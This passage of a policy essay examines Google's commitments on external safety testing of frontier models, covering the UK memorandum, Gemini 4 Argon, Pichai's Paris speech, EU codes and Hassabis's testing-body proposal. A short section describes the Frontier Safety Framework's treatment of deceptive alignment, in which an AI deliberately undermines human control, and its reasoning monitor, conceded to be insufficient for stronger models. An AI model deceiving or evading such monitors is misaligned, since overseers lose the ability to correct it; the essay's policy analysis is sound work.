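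The memorandum guarantees less access than its wording suggests. In 2023 Sunak spoke of "early or priority" access, but the memorandum includes only "priority" and does not specify over whom the institute has priority. It contains no promise of access before release, no minimum testing period and no commitment to publish results. "Technical access" might include a version without safeguards or only an ordinary interface with higher usage limits. The agreement is voluntary, "not legally binding", and lasts 36 months. Google could comply fully and still give the institute its next model the day after launch, as it may have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

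The same document covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to UK departments and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The institute is part of the department that signed, so the department may promote Google's products while its staff look for faults in them. The UK government wrote that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in procurement. That statement addresses favouritism in contracts, but not the awkwardness of publishing a bad result about a partner.

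### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and give it only to a restricted group (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On 13 October Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

In principle, this kind of staged release helps external testing. Testers can work on a nearly finished model while few people are able to misuse it, and Google can still change its plans without taking a product away from millions of users. A staged release also makes it less clear what counts as "pre-deployment". Under the definition in the parliamentarians' letter, a model that only selected users can reach has not been deployed, though those users may already rely on it.

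Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on "Independent External Safety Testing", with subsections on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It covers "Working with Other Third Parties" separately. This coverage is a clear advance on Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, which did not mention outside testers. But the headings do not show who the testers were, whether the UK institute was one of them, or when it got the model.

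### American review before British testing

In the same month as Argon's release, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

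On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

These reports name OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, so they give no evidence that Google received the same request. An administration official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That reasoning would also cover Google, an American company that announced Argon's restricted release between the request and the reported reversal. Either the policy was less general than the official claimed, or Google was asked too and, if it agreed, the institute would have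 missed the period when its tests could have been most useful.

The Seoul commitments offer the UK little protection here, since the text in AGORA's copy lets a company's home government decide which "other bodies" are appropriate evaluators. The December memorandum would not help much either, because Google can set it aside without breaking the law. Hassabis himself had called in July for a watchdog led by the United States. The UK does have one unusual advantage with Google because much of Google DeepMind is in London. Stan wrote that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order against Google would presumably cut off many of Google DeepMind's researchers, so the US government would find it harder to keep a Gemini model out of Britain than to withhold it from the British institute.

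## What Google argued for in Paris

### What Google DeepMind wanted from the summits

Nine months before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind asked governments to keep "a unique focus on frontier safety" at the summits so that they would not duplicate other international work on AI (Lue, 2024). In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Tom Lue, the company's general counsel, also hoped the scientific report begun at Bletchley Park would become permanent if it proved useful. He wanted governments, companies and researchers to agree on common tests for frontier models and avoid "a patchwork of national testing and governance regimes". He expected the French summit to continue this work.

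Common tests would help safety by letting governments compare results. They would also spare a company like Google, which sells almost everywhere, from having to pass a different test in each country. In Paris, Pichai made only the commercial argument.

### Pichai's speech

Pichai spoke on 10 February 2025, as the day's sessions were ending. Much of his prepared text, published in *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), is about products and their benefits. He described growing up in Chennai, where his family waited five years for a telephone, then discussed AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins), driverless cars, and flood forecasts covering 700 million people. He also said the price developers pay for AI processing had fallen by 97 per cent in 18 months.

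Pichai warned that AI's benefits were "not automatic or guaranteed" and depended on four things. He said countries needed more people and businesses creating or adopting AI products, a need he linked to Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weak productivity. They also needed training for workers and infrastructure, in which Google alone expected to invest about $75 billion in 2025. And everyone had to pursue the most useful applications "boldly" and "responsibly so that everyone can benefit".

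The risks he raised, all under this last heading, were inaccurate answers, misuse such as deepfakes, the effect on jobs, the demand for energy, and the gap between people with and without access. The text contains no reference to biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, the safety institutes or testing before release. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage about people escaping the Los Angeles wildfires.

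Pichai then gave four tests of good public policy:

- It addresses risks without blocking innovation.
- It builds on existing laws and fills the gaps in them, instead of creating "entirely new laws wholesale".
- It is aligned across countries.
- It drives investment in infrastructure, people and the use of AI, including by governments themselves.

Pichai did not ask for compulsory testing, but a government could require it and still satisfy all four points on his list. If existing law had no duty to submit a dangerous model for inspection, a new duty would fill a gap, and allied governments could adopt the same one.

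Near the end, he said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". He argued that every generation fears what a new technology will do to the next one, and is almost always wrong. He had learned mathematics with logarithmic tables and disliked watching his children use smartphones for it, but they "turned out just fine". This argument is reasonable for technologies whose harms appear slowly enough for people to correct them, but much weaker for a mass-casualty attack, which Google DeepMind had listed among the risks of future models six days earlier.

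### Hassabis on the race

Hassabis sounded more worried at an event Google held in Paris on 9 February. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have", was "perhaps 5 years" away, and that society needed to get ready for it and reduce some of the risks, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*.

His forecast has varied since then. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away and guessed that it would take one or two more big breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). By May 2026 he thought it could arrive in four years or even sooner, as he told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

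Many questions in Paris were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had alarmed investors in January with a strong and apparently cheap model. Hassabis called the model probably the best work he had seen from China but found "no actual new scientific advance" in it. On 10 February he told Bloomberg that DeepSeek's cost figure of under $6 million seemed to cover only the last round of training, and that Gemini was more efficient (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*).

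In the same week, Hassabis warned that racing makes AI harder to keep safe. He said in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules would work only if most countries accepted them, which seemed very difficult for the world: "Just look at climate." He had used climate change in 2023 to warn governments against delay, and now used it as evidence that they cooperate badly. He had no specific plan for improving cooperation beyond involving governments, companies, academics and civil society. In June 2025 he still thought cooperation looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

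Hassabis was therefore warning about a race while defending Gemini's place in it. The two positions are compatible, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, which is a good reason to want rules that bind everyone. But no such rules were in sight, so his argument gave Google little reason to slow down.

### Walker and the European code

Google does not seem to have published any speech Walker may have given at the summit. His best-known remark of the period came shortly before it, when he told Politico that the EU's draft code of practice was a "step in the wrong direction" at a critical time for Europe's competitiveness, as the technology news site DIGIT reported. The voluntary code helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and was meant to clarify subjects including third-party testing. Meta's Joel Kaplan was harsher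 and called the requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

Walker had made these arguments before. Less than four weeks after Bletchley Park, he told a Brussels audience that Europe needed AI to regain its competitive edge (Walker, 2023, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*). Foo reported for Reuters that he wanted the EU to aim for the best AI rules, not the first. The following June, *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024) called AI "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well".

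On 30 July 2025 Walker announced that Google would sign the finished code. He thought the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals but still worried that the code and the Act would slow AI down. He objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets, according to Kroet's *Google will sign up to EU’s AI Code despite concerns*. Companies that signed could expect more legal certainty and fewer inspections than those that refused, so Google's signature doesn't prove it was enthusiastic. Google could still have refused, as Meta did.

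In Brussels that autumn, Walker asked for regulation that was "focused, aligned and balanced", which meant filling gaps in the law, harmonising rules across borders and leaving room for innovation. This is close to Pichai's list. Walker also wanted regulators "to oversee outputs, not inputs" and focus on AI's real-world effects. Taken strictly, that would leave little room for compulsory tests before release, because an unreleased model has had no effects on the public. But he may only have meant that governments shouldn't dictate how companies train their models. In July 2026 Google signed another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

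### The safety framework and the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, before the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul, Google DeepMind published version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework centres on "critical capability levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm. A model reaches one level if it can cut the cost of a high-impact cyber-attack by a factor of ten or more, and another if it can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

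According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), staff intend to test the company's most powerful models regularly and to set a warning threshold below each capability level, so that they are alerted before a model reaches it. They then judge how close the model is and plan a response. If the model has reached a capability level for misuse, they must write a safety case, a checkable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release.

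Version 2 also recommended how strongly to protect models from theft at each level. It was the first version to address "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The initial safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) concedes that this will probably not be enough for models that reason much better. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Lue said that tests and safeguards had to change because of new reasoning models and AI agents.

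This was serious technical work, which suggests that Google still cared about severe risks in February 2025. But Google DeepMind kept a lot of discretion. It said it "may" use external evaluators if it needs their expertise. If the available safeguards are inadequate, its response "may involve" a pause, whereas in Seoul it had agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case. Its adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company thanked the UK institute for its input but gave it no role in testing.

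The definition of general release is also narrow. It covers public deployments "intended for production use" without significant restrictions, so it arguably excludes an "experimental" launch like Gemini 2.5 Pro's six weeks after the summit. The company has since revised the framework twice. In *Google DeepMind’s Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, frontierrisk still found that the framework relied on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

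Google revised its AI Principles on the same day, dropping the bans on weapons and some surveillance that its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* had still listed. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Manyika and Hassabis argued that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

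Google said it would still respect international law and human rights, and would assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It had already used that test for technologies likely to cause overall harm. A weapons project could now pass the test, whereas Google would previously have refused it outright.

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change "deeply concerning" and argued that it showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace law. The title goes further than the announcement, which did not mention weapons. The campaigners also admitted that nobody knew how closely Google had followed the old principles, though its workers had at least been able to cite them. Their main point still seems right and also applies to the summit pledges, since Google wrote these promises itself and could withdraw them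 in a blog post. The company kept the revised principles in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026).

### What Google funded

Google joined at least two initiatives launched at the summit. One was Current AI, a foundation for "public interest" AI with $400 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names Google as a funder and core partner. The foundation planned to pay for public datasets, open-source tools and audits of AI systems. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) reports that it hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

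The other was ROOST, a non-profit that makes free software for online safety, including tools to detect and report child sexual abuse material. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) lists Google as a founding partner, along with OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, and reports more than $27 million raised for four years. Neither organisation published Google's share. Both do useful work, and Current AI's auditing grants could support outside scrutiny of models like Google's, but neither was set up to test frontier models before release.

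### A changed company or a changed agenda

Google's most prominent message in Paris was Pichai's call not to miss out on AI, whereas in 2023 it had been Hassabis's call for caution. Either the company had changed its position or it was adapting to the hosts' different agenda.

People expected the Paris summit to have a more innovation-friendly theme than earlier meetings, according to Duball, in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) judged that attention had moved "almost exclusively" to competition, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticised the "boosterism". Politicians were as keen to promote AI as executives were. President Emmanuel Macron pitched France's nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug", Axios reported.

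The agenda did not stop anyone from raising severe risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, issued a statement asking for "greater focus and urgency" and for AI's risks to be a central feature of the next summit. Pichai could have said something similar. Google DeepMind had asked for a focus on frontier safety the year before, and the company does not seem to have complained publicly when France dropped it.

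The change also looks larger than it was because different people were speaking. Hassabis worried about risk and wanted international rules both in 2023 and in Paris. Walker worried about European competitiveness in both years. The revised AI Principles are the clearest case of a changed position, and who hosted the summit doesn't explain the revision. Google attributed it to global competition.

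Pichai's speech at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 is of limited help here because India's agenda also focused on spreading the benefits. Pichai (2026), in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, promoted a $15 billion investment in India and discussed responsibility mostly in terms of access, jobs and tools for spotting AI-generated content. He again left out safety institutes and testing before release. But he was friendlier to regulation than in Paris, and said governments had a "vital role" in "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks", without the conditions he had attached there. Hassabis attended the same summit and warned that more autonomous systems might do things their designers did not intend. He wanted international cooperation or "at least minimum standards", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global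 Cooperation*. The two men seem to divide the work, with Pichai promoting the technology and Hassabis discussing its dangers.

Hassabis's July 2026 proposal is a better test, because he made it when no summit host was setting the agenda. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

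This goes well beyond anything Google is known to have accepted at Bletchley Park. It is strong evidence that Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, had not stopped caring about frontier safety, but weaker evidence about Google as a whole, because he published it as a personal essay. Circumstances had also changed. In June the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, which Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call". A company facing that kind of intervention has good commercial reasons to prefer a predictable test.

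The proposal is also milder than Amodei's, which called for a federal agency able to block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme in which developers hand over models "up to 30 days" before launch, so a developer could do so two days before and still comply. His plan might satisfy Pichai's preference for building on existing law. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, already has explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies. But compulsory tests for AI models would probably still need a new law.

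ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why developers in other countries, especially China, would submit to an American body when the only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the US market. Hassabis did not mention the UK institute in his essay, although he had signed the memorandum with the British government seven months earlier.
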